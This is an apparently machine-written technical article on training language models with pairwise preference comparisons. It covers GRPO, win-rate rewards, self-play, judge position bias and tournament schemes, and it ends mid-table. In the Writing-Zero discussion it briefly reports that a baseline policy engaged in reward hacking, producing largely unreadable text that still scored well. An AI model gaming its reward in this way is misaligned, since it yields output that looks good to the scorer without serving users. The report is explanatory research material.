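# General preference reinforcement learning: training a language model online on pairwise comparisons

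## What is general preference reinforcement learning?

General preference reinforcement learning trains a language model on judgements that one response is better than another. During training, the model keeps producing new responses, a judge (a person or, far more often, another model) compares them in pairs, and each update raises the probability of the responses that tend to win. The method is called "general" because it needs only a probability, for each pair, that one response beats the other. Most training on human preferences also assumes that every response has a single quality score and that a comparison reflects only the gap between two scores.

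Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). In December 2023, a team mostly at Google DeepMind posted *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which presented a version for language models without the single-score assumption. The name General Preference Reinforcement Learning came later and refers to one algorithm, GPRL, which Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) presented in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* in May 2026.

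### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model builds the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training shifts probability from worse responses to better ones.

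To do that, the training procedure needs a number, called the reward, for each response. People rarely supply one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline; the other suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller can pick the better response at once, but would struggle to score responses out of ten consistently across thousands of prompts.

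The usual remedy is a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. The first is to train a model to follow instructions. The second is to collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The third is to sample responses from the language model and optimise it against the reward model's scores.

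The optimisation in the last step uses a policy gradient, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases the average reward:

average over sampled responses of [ r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The second factor is the direction that makes response y more likely, and the reward r sets how far to move along it. The reward does not have to be a smooth function of the text, so it can come from a person, a program or another network. Subtracting a baseline (any number that does not depend on the response) from the reward leaves the average direction unchanged and can make the estimate much less noisy.

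A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its score alone may end up producing strange text that happens to score well. The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

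The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses. A policy that moves to 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.37. If a policy instead puts half its probability on a response that the reference model gives a one-in-a-million chance, that response alone contributes about 6.6. The penalty is therefore small for choosing among responses the reference model might well have written and large for favoring ones it would almost never write. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, say this is why the penalty helps against degenerate outputs.

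### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model produces scores, while the data consist of comparisons, so something has to link the two. Almost always it is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. As in chess ratings, only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

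One justification for the formula above comes from the theory of choice. It assumes that a labeller perceives each response's true score plus some random error, and picks the response with the larger total. Zeng and colleagues show that the formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs in the data.

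A thousand responses to one prompt form nearly half a million pairs, and Bradley-Terry predicts the result of every pair from just a thousand scores. But it also requires the odds to multiply along a chain. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time. A panel of real judges might well prefer A to C only 80% of the time. The panel would still rank the responses consistently, with A above B and B above C, but no set of scores would reproduce all three percentages.

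### Preferences that no score can explain

The failure is more serious when preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Such preferences are called intransitive or cyclic. Two lines of algebra rule them out for any set of scores:

P(A beats B) > ½ and P(B beats C) > ½ imply r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C).

Therefore r(A) > r(C), which makes P(C beats A) < ½.

The argument requires only that the response with the higher score has a better than even chance of being preferred, whatever the exact shape of σ. It also applies to a more elaborate reward model, as long as the model outputs one number per response.

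Whether individual people hold cyclic preferences is an old dispute in psychology. The case for general preferences does not depend on it, because a cycle can come out of a group whose members are all consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses, a form of what voting theorists know as Condorcet's paradox:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
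|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority, and the majorities form a cycle. Preference datasets typically pool the judgements of many labellers, so such cycles can occur in practice, although this example does not show how common they are.

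Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model's best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the mix of responses that supplied the training pairs. If A, B and C appear equally often, each wins half the time on average, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each response in a pair, although people prefer one of them two to one. Now let C make up half of the mix and A and B a quarter each. B's average win rate rises to about 54%, because B beats C, and A's falls to about 46%, because A loses to C. The fitted scores now rank B first and A last, although the three people's preferences have not changed. A reward model fitted to cyclic preferences thus depends partly on the mix of responses in its training data.

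A general preference avoids both problems by imposing less structure. For each prompt x and pair of responses y and y′, it gives the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y′. The only constraint is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to 1. It can therefore represent the three-person cycle as three probabilities of two-thirds. With a perfect fit and unlimited data, these probabilities do not depend on how often each response appeared, but a model learned from limited data will still be more accurate on the kinds of response it has seen.

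Giving up scores complicates training. When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so the natural target becomes a Nash policy, meaning a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Policy gradients still need a number for each sampled response. A common choice is the response's win rate against the policy, which is the average probability that it beats a fresh sample from that policy.

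### GRPO: turning rewards into updates

Much recent work on language models, GPRL included, builds on an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares responses to the same prompt with one another. For each prompt it proceeds as follows:

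1. Sample a group of G responses from the current policy.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation. The result is the advantage of each response: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. Update the policy to raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower that of responses with negative ones, within limits.

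Suppose four responses have scores of 2, 4, 4 and 10. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. Dividing each score's deviation from the mean (−3, −1, −1 and 5) by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes the two responses that scored 4 less likely, even though their scores are positive, because they scored below the mean. Multiplying all four scores by ten would not change the advantages.

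Some implementations compute the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G. In the example, that raises it to 3.46 and shrinks the top advantage to 1.44. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a different update rule for GRPO, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and reward diversity. Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a trivial difference into a full-sized update, because scores of 4.9 and 5.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 10. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, left the division out for this reason. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the comparison contributes nothing to the update.

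The limits in step 4 come from clipping. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO maximises, averaged over the tokens and responses in the group,

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, the best response in the example stops earning credit for a token once that token's probability has risen by 20%. The worst response has an advantage of −1, and its tokens gain nothing from falling by more than 20%. If an update accidentally makes a bad response more likely, however, the full pressure to reverse it remains. Clipping matters when a trainer takes several steps on one batch of samples. In the original experiments, which drew 64 responses per question, *DeepSeekMath* describes a single update per batch, and at the start of that update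 ρ is exactly 1.

GRPO can use scores from any source, so general preference RL can replace the reward model with something that turns comparisons into numbers and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

### Where the methods sit

The main methods differ in the kind of feedback they use and how often they sample new responses. The feedback can be a program's check of the answer, a scalar score, or a comparison. Offline training uses a fixed dataset throughout. Iterative training samples a new batch each round and trains on it before sampling again. Online training samples new responses at every update.

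Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, such as a unit test for code, to check each answer. The reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a stored set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and General Preference Optimization (GPO) fall between these two methods because they use pairwise win probabilities but generate new samples only once per round.

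| Method | Source of feedback | Sampling | Assumes one score per response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Program that checks the answer | Online | Yes, right or wrong |
| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | Scalar reward model | Online | Yes, usually Bradley-Terry |
| DPO | Comparisons | Offline | Yes, Bradley-Terry |
| SPPO, GPO | Comparisons | Iterative | No |
| Nash learning from human feedback | Comparisons | Online | No |
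| GPRL | Comparisons | Online | No |

The last two rows of the table are general preference RL. The source of feedback is not enough to identify the approach. DPO also trains on comparisons, but it is not general preference RL because its loss function has the Bradley-Terry formula built in.

Fresh samples matter because a policy changes as it trains, and old samples gradually stop resembling its current output. *DeepSeekMath* tested this on mathematics questions by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One run used answers sampled at the start, while the online run used answers sampled from the current model throughout training. The two runs performed about equally well early on, but the online run did clearly better later. The answers could be checked for correctness, so the experiment supports online sampling in general but doesn't show how much it helps when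 the feedback is a comparison.

The boundaries between these methods are not settled in the literature. Umer and colleagues use a similar classification but place the Nash learning algorithm among methods that rely on static or periodically refreshed data. This leaves GPRL as the only method in their classification that trains online with a reward richer than a single score. However, Munos and colleagues describe sampling a response from the policy under training for each gradient step and using its preference probability as the reward, which is online by any ordinary definition. GPRL's novelty is therefore narrower than the classification suggests. It combines a GRPO-style update with the General Preference Model (GPM), which represents each response as a vector instead of a score, and it keeps the components of that comparison separate until late in the calculation.

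## How does a comparison between two responses become a reward?

GRPO needs one number for each response, while a judge of pairs gives one number for each pair. Averaging closes the gap. Choose an opponent, which is simply another policy μ answering the same prompt, and work out how often a response y would beat a response drawn from it:

w_μ(y) = Σ μ(y′) × P(y ≻ y′)

The sum runs over every response y′ the opponent might give. (The prompt x is the same throughout, so the formulas omit it.) This sum is the win rate of y against μ, which general preference RL uses as the reward. This reward follows directly from the goal of beating the opponent as often as possible.

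### From the objective to the gradient

Suppose the policy π should beat μ as often as it can without moving far from the reference model π₀:

J(π) = P(π ≻ μ) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here P(π ≻ μ) is the probability that a response from π beats a response from μ. Grouping its terms by the policy's own response gives

P(π ≻ μ) = Σ π(y) × w_μ(y)

which is an ordinary average reward, with the win rate in the place of a reward model's score. Only π(y) depends on the parameters in training. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇ log π(y), the gradient is again an average over sampled responses:

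∇P(π ≻ μ) = average over y from π of [ w_μ(y) × ∇ log π(y) ]

The KL penalty contributes a term of its own, and a baseline of ½ leaves the average direction unchanged. Altogether, the weight on ∇ log π(y) is

w_μ(y) − ½ − β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

A response therefore becomes more likely if its win rate against the opponent exceeds one half by enough to offset its share of the penalty.

Munos and colleagues draw only one opponent response y′ for each update and use P(y ≻ y′) in place of w_μ(y). This estimate is noisy but correct on average, because the average of P(y ≻ y′) over y′ is the win rate. For the same reason, a single human verdict, recorded as 1 or 0, can replace the probability. The method then needs no preference model, but it needs people to judge responses as soon as the policy produces them.

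### Choosing an opponent

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the opponent μ never changes. The win rate against μ, w_μ(y), is then a fixed reward function, so standard reinforcement learning applies, and the best policy has an explicit formula: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(w_μ(y) / β).

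A fixed opponent becomes less useful as the policy improves. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that, under the rating model used in chess, training against a much weaker player yields almost no gradient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores five points above its opponent wins 99.3% of the time, and increasing that lead to six points adds only 0.4 percentage points. Gaining one point against an equal opponent adds 23 percentage points. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge the small differences, but also the judge's errors.

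Self-play avoids the problem by using the current policy as the opponent, so the competition is always even. The opponent can also be, for example, a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. The choice of opponent affects how much computation judging takes and how stable training is.

### Why the opponent must stay fixed during the step

In self-play, the policy π takes both places in the objective. A policy beats itself exactly half the time, however good or bad its responses are, so P(π ≻ π) = ½ for every π. If the trainer differentiates the whole expression, the preference term's gradient is therefore zero.

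The product rule gives the gradient two terms, one for the policy as a player and one for the policy as an opponent. Making a strong response more likely helps the player but also strengthens the opponent. These two effects cancel exactly because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. Only the KL penalty would remain, so training would pull the policy back to the reference model.

A policy might split its probability evenly between two responses, one of which beats the other 80% of the time. If the probability of the better response then rises to 60%, the new policy beats the old one 53% of the time, but still wins 50% of the time against itself.

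The remedy is to treat the opponent as a constant while computing the gradient (a "stop-gradient"), and to use the updated policy as the opponent at the next step. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this as generating data from the policy without differentiating through the data generation. It also shows that the online version of Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) has an expected update in the same direction as self-play, although its loss is quite different and fits the ratio of two responses' probabilities by least squares.

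### Estimating the win rate from a group

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute w_π(y) exactly. GRPO, however, already samples a group of G responses to each prompt, and each response can use the rest of the group as its opponents:

ŵᵢ = 1/(G − 1) × Σ P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ), over all j other than i

The other responses are independent samples from the same policy, so ŵᵢ equals the true win rate on average. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposed this kind of reward under the name Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO, a different algorithm from SPPO). The paper tested SPO on simulated control tasks and left language models to later work.

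Win rates within a group have a property that ordinary rewards lack. Subtract ½ from each and add them up:

Σ (ŵᵢ − ½) = 1/(G − 1) × Σ [ P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) − ½ ], over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

Every pair appears twice in the sum on the right, once in each order. If yᵢ beats yⱼ 80% of the time, one entry is +0.3 and the other is −0.3. All the entries cancel this way, so the centred win rates sum to zero and the group's mean win rate is exactly ½, whichever responses the policy samples. The group mean that GRPO subtracts is therefore the same baseline of ½ as in the derivation.

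GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the derivation does not require. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the better response wins with probability 0.51 or 0.99, so they no longer reflect the judge's confidence.

### A reward that moves with the policy

A reward model gives a response the same score throughout training, unless someone retrains the model. A win rate against the current policy changes whenever the policy does. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, and that a response meeting a copy of itself wins half the time. If the policy samples A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the win rate of C is

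0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59

The same calculation for the other responses, and for a policy that has moved most of its probability from A to C, gives:

| Response | Win rate when the policy samples A, B, C with 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Win rate when the policy samples A, B, C with 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The judge's verdict on each pair is the same in both columns, but C falls from the best response to a below-average one, and B rises from the worst to the best. The ranking changes because the policy at first mostly produces A, which C beats, and later mostly produces C, which B beats.

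Swamy and colleagues call this a "policy-dependent reward model" and liken it to a curriculum, since the policy always has to improve on its current behavior. *REBEL* (2024), which trains a policy by regression on differences in reward, also treats general preferences as a reward function that changes at every iteration.

Because Bradley-Terry scores depend on the mix of responses in the training data, a reward model fitted to samples from the policy in the first column would also rank C first. The difference is that a fixed model would still rank C first after the policy had moved to C. Swamy and colleagues note that refitting the model often enough would largely remove this difference. In their experiments, freezing the reward model partway through training consistently hurt performance. This supports keeping the reward current, although a frozen model can also fail because it is less accurate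 on unfamiliar behaviour.

How much the reward moves as the policy changes depends on the preferences. If Bradley-Terry holds, a response with a higher score has a higher win rate against any opponent, so the win rates change but their order does not. Otherwise, the order can change even if the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A would ordinarily be considered the best response because it beats both others. But if the policy produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, B's win rate is 0.81 and A's is only 0.59, because B is better at beating the response that the policy usually gives. A overtakes B only after C has become rarer.

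### What a single number leaves out

Each response still receives one number per update, and many different sets of results produce the same number. Suppose a group contains one each of A, B and C from the cycle. Each response beats one rival with probability 0.8 and loses to the other with probability 0.8, so all three have a win rate of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. A judge indifferent among the three would have produced the same update.

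The cycle thus affects training only through the other responses the policy sampled. If a group of four contains A three times and B once, A's win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.2, and the update does not reflect that C beats A. When the policy samples C 10% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight contain no C. Averaged over many groups, the estimates are still correct, but any single update may miss the response that completes the cycle.

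Umer and colleagues object to a different loss of information. Their preference model splits each comparison into several components, and adding these up before computing advantages hides whether a response won narrowly on all of them or won heavily on one and lost on the rest. GPRL adds the components up later, but it still summarises the comparisons as one number per response.

### Win probabilities or log-odds?

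The derivation above averages probabilities. The main alternative is to convert each probability to log-odds before averaging:

s(y ≻ y′) = log [ P(y ≻ y′) / (1 − P(y ≻ y′)) ]

This score is zero for an even match and has no upper or lower limit. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the General Preference Model together with GPO, an iterative method that averages these scores. GPRL also uses them, one component at a time.

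The case for log-odds is that they extend the usual method. Under Bradley-Terry, s(y ≻ y′) is r(y) − r(y′), so the average score against any opponent is r(y) minus a constant. The constant does not affect the update, so training reduces to ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward. Training on win probabilities does not reduce to RLHF in this way. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, acknowledge that they chose win probability "mostly for historical reasons" and that their analysis would also apply to log-odds with slight changes.

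The case against log-odds is that they overvalue near-certain wins. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log-odds as raising one from 50% to about 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. If y beats y′ in every comparison in the data, the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy never produces y′, no matter how large β is. Small samples make this likely. If the true probability is 80%, three independent judgements will all favour the better response just over half the time. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

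Two features of current methods reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues rescale each response's vector to unit length, which helps keep the scores bounded. GRPO's normalisation also limits any advantage in a group of eight to about 2.6, whatever the raw scores. One extreme comparison can still dominate the average, so that the others have little effect.

The two averages rank responses identically if Bradley-Terry holds, since both then follow r. They also agree in the three-response cycle, where every comparison is equally lopsided. They can disagree when Bradley-Terry fails and some wins are much more decisive than others. Suppose that the policy gives responses X and Y equally often, and compare two candidates, D and E:

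| Candidate | Beats X | Beats Y | Average win probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99% | 40% | 0.695 | 2.09 |
| E | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 1.10 |

E scores higher on win probability because it usually beats either response, but D scores higher on log-odds because its near-certain win over X outweighs its more frequent losses to Y.

Even where the rankings agree, the size of the gaps between scores can matter, because a policy spreads its probability over many responses. Munos and colleagues observe that maximising the average score and maximising the chance of winning can favour different policies, even when Bradley-Terry holds perfectly. Suppose the opponent always gives a response that scores 0. A policy whose responses all score 1 wins 73% of the time. A policy that scores 5 half the time and −1 the other half has a higher average score, 2, but wins only 63% of the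 time.

The choice between win probability and log-odds matters less for the final solution. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study a game between two policies in which the payoff is any function Ψ of the win probability t. When one response beats every other, the solution is certain to be that response if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for t above one half and less than Ψ(½) for t below it. Both win probability and log-odds satisfy this weak condition. They also satisfy the stricter condition Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), which makes centred rewards cancel within a group. These results assume no exact ties and no KL penalty, and they concern the exact solution of the game, so they do not show which average trains better.

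Zhang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO, which uses win probabilities, and with GPO, which replaces them with log-odds. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for response length, after three rounds of training. They were measured on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's responses with a reference set.

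| Model that supplied the preferences | SPPO (win probability) | GPO (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2 billion parameters | 40.01 | 42.21 |
| General Preference Model, 2 billion | 36.06 | 37.74 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion | 42.55 | 40.37 |
| General Preference Model, 8 billion | 39.45 | 38.98 |

On this measure, GPO does better with the smaller preference models but worse with the larger ones, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistently better. Both methods are iterative, so the comparison doesn't show which average works better when the policy samples new responses at every update.

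## Which responses should be compared, and at what cost?

Estimating a win rate for every response in a group means comparing each response with all the others. A group of G responses contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16. If the judge is a language model that reads both responses in one prompt, each pair takes one call, or two if the judge sees the pair in both orders. Covering every pair in both orders therefore takes 56 calls for 8 responses and 240 for 16, while scoring each response alone takes only 8 and 16. (The General Preference Model avoids most of this cost, because it reads each response once and then compares vectors.)

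*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips, with 16 responses to each of eight prompts. Scoring the responses one at a time took 128 judge calls, 0.29 million tokens and 57 minutes. Comparing every pair in one order took 960 calls, 3.87 million tokens and just over two hours.

### Position bias

Judges need to see both orders because of position bias, a tendency to favour a response for its place in the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judge models on pairs of news summaries of similar length. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least. Other tests found comparable rates, averaging 31% across eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) and ranging from 25% to 76% across three judges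 in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

The favoured position varies. Zarei and colleagues found that it was usually the one next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an order effect in 908 comparisons. It picked whichever response came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. Responses from one policy to the same prompt are often close in quality, and the bias is strongest in such cases, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

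Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels a constant position bias. Suppose a judge gives A log-odds of 0.4 over B on merit, and adds 1.0 for whichever response comes first. With A first, the log-odds are 1.4 and A wins 80% of the time. With B first, they are −0.6 and A wins 35% of the time. The average is 0.4, which matches the log-odds on merit and corresponds to A winning 60% of the time. If the judge returns only a verdict, it picks A in one order and B in the other, and the trainer has to record a tie or drop the pair.

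Within a GRPO group, the order of sampling is unrelated to quality, so over many groups position bias favours no particular kind of response, but it still adds noise. For example, a response might be 10 percentage points more likely to win when it comes first and 10 points less likely when it comes second. If the judge always sees the earlier sample first, the first of eight equally good responses gets a win rate of 60% and the last gets 40%. Choosing the order of each pair at random requires no extra comparisons and lets most of this error average out.

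### What a comparison adds to a score

The argument for spending extra computation on comparisons is that absolute scores often fail to separate responses from the same policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call this "discriminative collapse". As the policy improves, its responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. In an example group that the judge scored repeatedly, the scores of a single response varied about as much as the scores of different responses. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies this noise along with the real differences.

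Comparing two responses in a single call can help in two ways. The same standard applies to both, whereas a judge that scores them in separate calls may be stricter in one than in the other. The judge may also notice that one response misses a constraint in the prompt, even if it would have given both 8 out of 10 separately.

### One opponent for each response

The cheapest schemes give each response a single opponent. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, introduced Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which works as follows:

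1. Sample a group of responses and pick one at random as the reference.
2. Compare every other response with the reference.
3. Give a response an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it does not, with no further normalisation.
4. Discard the prompt if the verdicts are too lopsided, meaning that their sum exceeds 60% of the group size in either direction.

This takes 7 comparisons for a group of 8 and 15 for a group of 16. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says this reduces the growth in judge calls from quadratic to linear.

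The reward is still correct on average. A response with a win rate of 0.6 gets an average advantage of 0.2, which is twice its margin over one half. But a single verdict estimates that win rate with a standard deviation of 0.49, while averaging over 15 opponents reduces this to 0.13. Every response's reward also depends on how good the same reference happens to be. If the reference is the best in the group, every other response loses and the update pushes them all down. Step 4 removes such cases, but it does so by discarding whole prompts. With a perfectly consistent judge and 16 responses, it discards a prompt whenever the reference ranks in the top three or bottom three.

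Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on mostly Chinese writing prompts. Their judge writes a critique and then scores both responses. The baseline used GRPO with a scalar reward model. On an in-house test set scored by a separate reward model, BRPO reached 3.84 and the baseline 2.83, up from 1.23 before training. The baseline scored higher on the public WritingBench, with 8.87 to BRPO's 8.29, but Jia and colleagues attribute that to reward hacking, since its responses had become largely unreadable. When both methods started from a fine-tuned model, the in-house scores were closer, at 3.93 for BRPO and 3.69 for the baseline. Human raters called the responses equal on 120 prompts, preferred BRPO's on 28 and preferred the baseline's on 18, a difference between the methods that chance could easily produce. The reward model and the comparison scheme changed together,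 so these results do not isolate the effect of BRPO.

*ArenaFlow* comes closer to doing so. It trained Qwen3-8B on several rewards, with the same judge and initial fine-tuning each time, and showed the judge only the final answers. It then tested the models on Open-Travel, a trip-planning benchmark where judges compare a model's plans with those of strong proprietary models. Training on absolute scores left the win rate at 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning. BRPO reached 25.8% with about as many judge calls, and all-pairs win rates (the reward used by Pref-GRPO) reached 32.2% with about eight times as many. Comparing responses helped even with about the same number of judge calls, and making more comparisons helped further. The results have no error bars, and BRPO also computes advantages differently from the other two methods.

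*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the group into disjoint pairs and judges each pair in both orders, which takes only G calls. A response that wins both times gets a positive reward, scaled down if it is longer than the shortest winner, and its opponent gets a negative one. If the verdicts conflict, both responses are dropped from the update. Each response's reward again depends on a single opponent, so pairing two excellent responses still produces a loser. Dropping conflicting verdicts removes the least reliable comparisons, but if swapping the order changed the judge's verdict on a quarter to a half of pairs, the same share of the policy's responses would be wasted.

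They trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to play characters, and used PPO and GRPO with scalar rewards as baselines. Their method's average role-playing score was higher than GRPO's for the 3-billion model (4.17 against 4.06) and the 1.5-billion model (4.21 against 3.97), but lower for the smallest (4.05 against 4.15). The method also rewards diversity within the group, but the 3-billion model averaged 4.23 without that reward, so its advantage over GRPO came from the comparisons and the length adjustment.

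The opponent can also come from outside the group. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares each response with a stored reference answer and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each prompt has several references, written by the initial policy and four stronger models, and after a win the prompt moves on to the next better reference. The judge sees each pair only once, which halves the number of judge calls. The policy's response always comes second, which Lei and colleagues chose to make winning harder, assuming that judges favour the first response. The *BayesJudge* figures show that some judges favour the second, which would make winning easier. Either way, every response to a prompt faces the same bias, so it affects the difficulty of winning more than the ranking within a group.

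The main experiments used PPO on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models already fine-tuned for writing. In an ablation with one fixed reference per prompt, training on comparisons raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 83.71 to 86.98, while training on absolute scores raised it to 84.50. Part of that gap may come from showing the judge a good answer to measure against.

Reference strength mattered mainly when it was too high. References from the initial policy led to a score of 86.80, nearly the same as with references from the stronger Qwen-Plus. Using the best available reference for every prompt led to 82.51, below the starting model's score. A reference that almost always wins provides little to learn from. If each response has a 5% chance of beating it, all eight responses in a group will lose about two-thirds of the time. Raising the difficulty gradually gave an average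 of 84.49 over three benchmarks, compared with 83.41 with no schedule.

### Tournaments

A tournament uses more comparisons than a single reference but concentrates them on the stronger responses. Its weakness is the draw. In a random knockout among eight, the best and second-best responses meet before the final three times in seven, and the second-best then finishes too low. ArenaRL reduces this risk by seeding:

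1. Generate one response by always taking the most probable token, and sample the others at random.
2. Compare each sampled response with the first one, and use the scores to seed the bracket.
3. Run a knockout in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, and so on.
4. Rank the responses by how far they got, breaking ties by their average score.
5. Convert the ranks to evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, and normalise them as in GRPO.

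Seeding and the knockout each take G − 1 comparisons. ArenaRL judges every pair in both orders and adds the scores, so each comparison takes two calls.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, run several tournaments so that one unlucky draw matters less. In each tournament, they shuffle the responses, split them into heats of two or four, and have the judge pick the better half of each heat. Winners earn a point and advance. Each response's reward is its total points across the tournaments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the group. One tournament among eight responses takes seven judge calls with heats of two and three with heats of four.

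| Scheme | Comparisons, G = 8 | Comparisons, G = 16 | Treatment of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | Varies |
| Random group member (BRPO) | 7 | 15 | Judge trained on both orders |
| Disjoint pairs | 4 | 8 | Both orders, conflicts dropped |
| Stored reference (Writing-RL) | 8 | 16 | Policy's response always second |
| Seeded knockout (ArenaRL) | 14 | 30 | Both orders, scores added |
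| Repeated knockout, heats of two (Tournament-GRPO) | 7 per tournament | 15 per tournament | Random shuffle |

### What ranks discard

ArenaRL's reward is the share of the other responses that a response outranks. With a judge whose verdicts are always certain and consistent, a correct ranking makes this equal to the win rate. The two differ when some comparisons are close. Suppose A beats each of B, C and D 95% of the time, and those three are almost evenly matched:

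| Response | Win rate | Advantage from win rate | Advantage from rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
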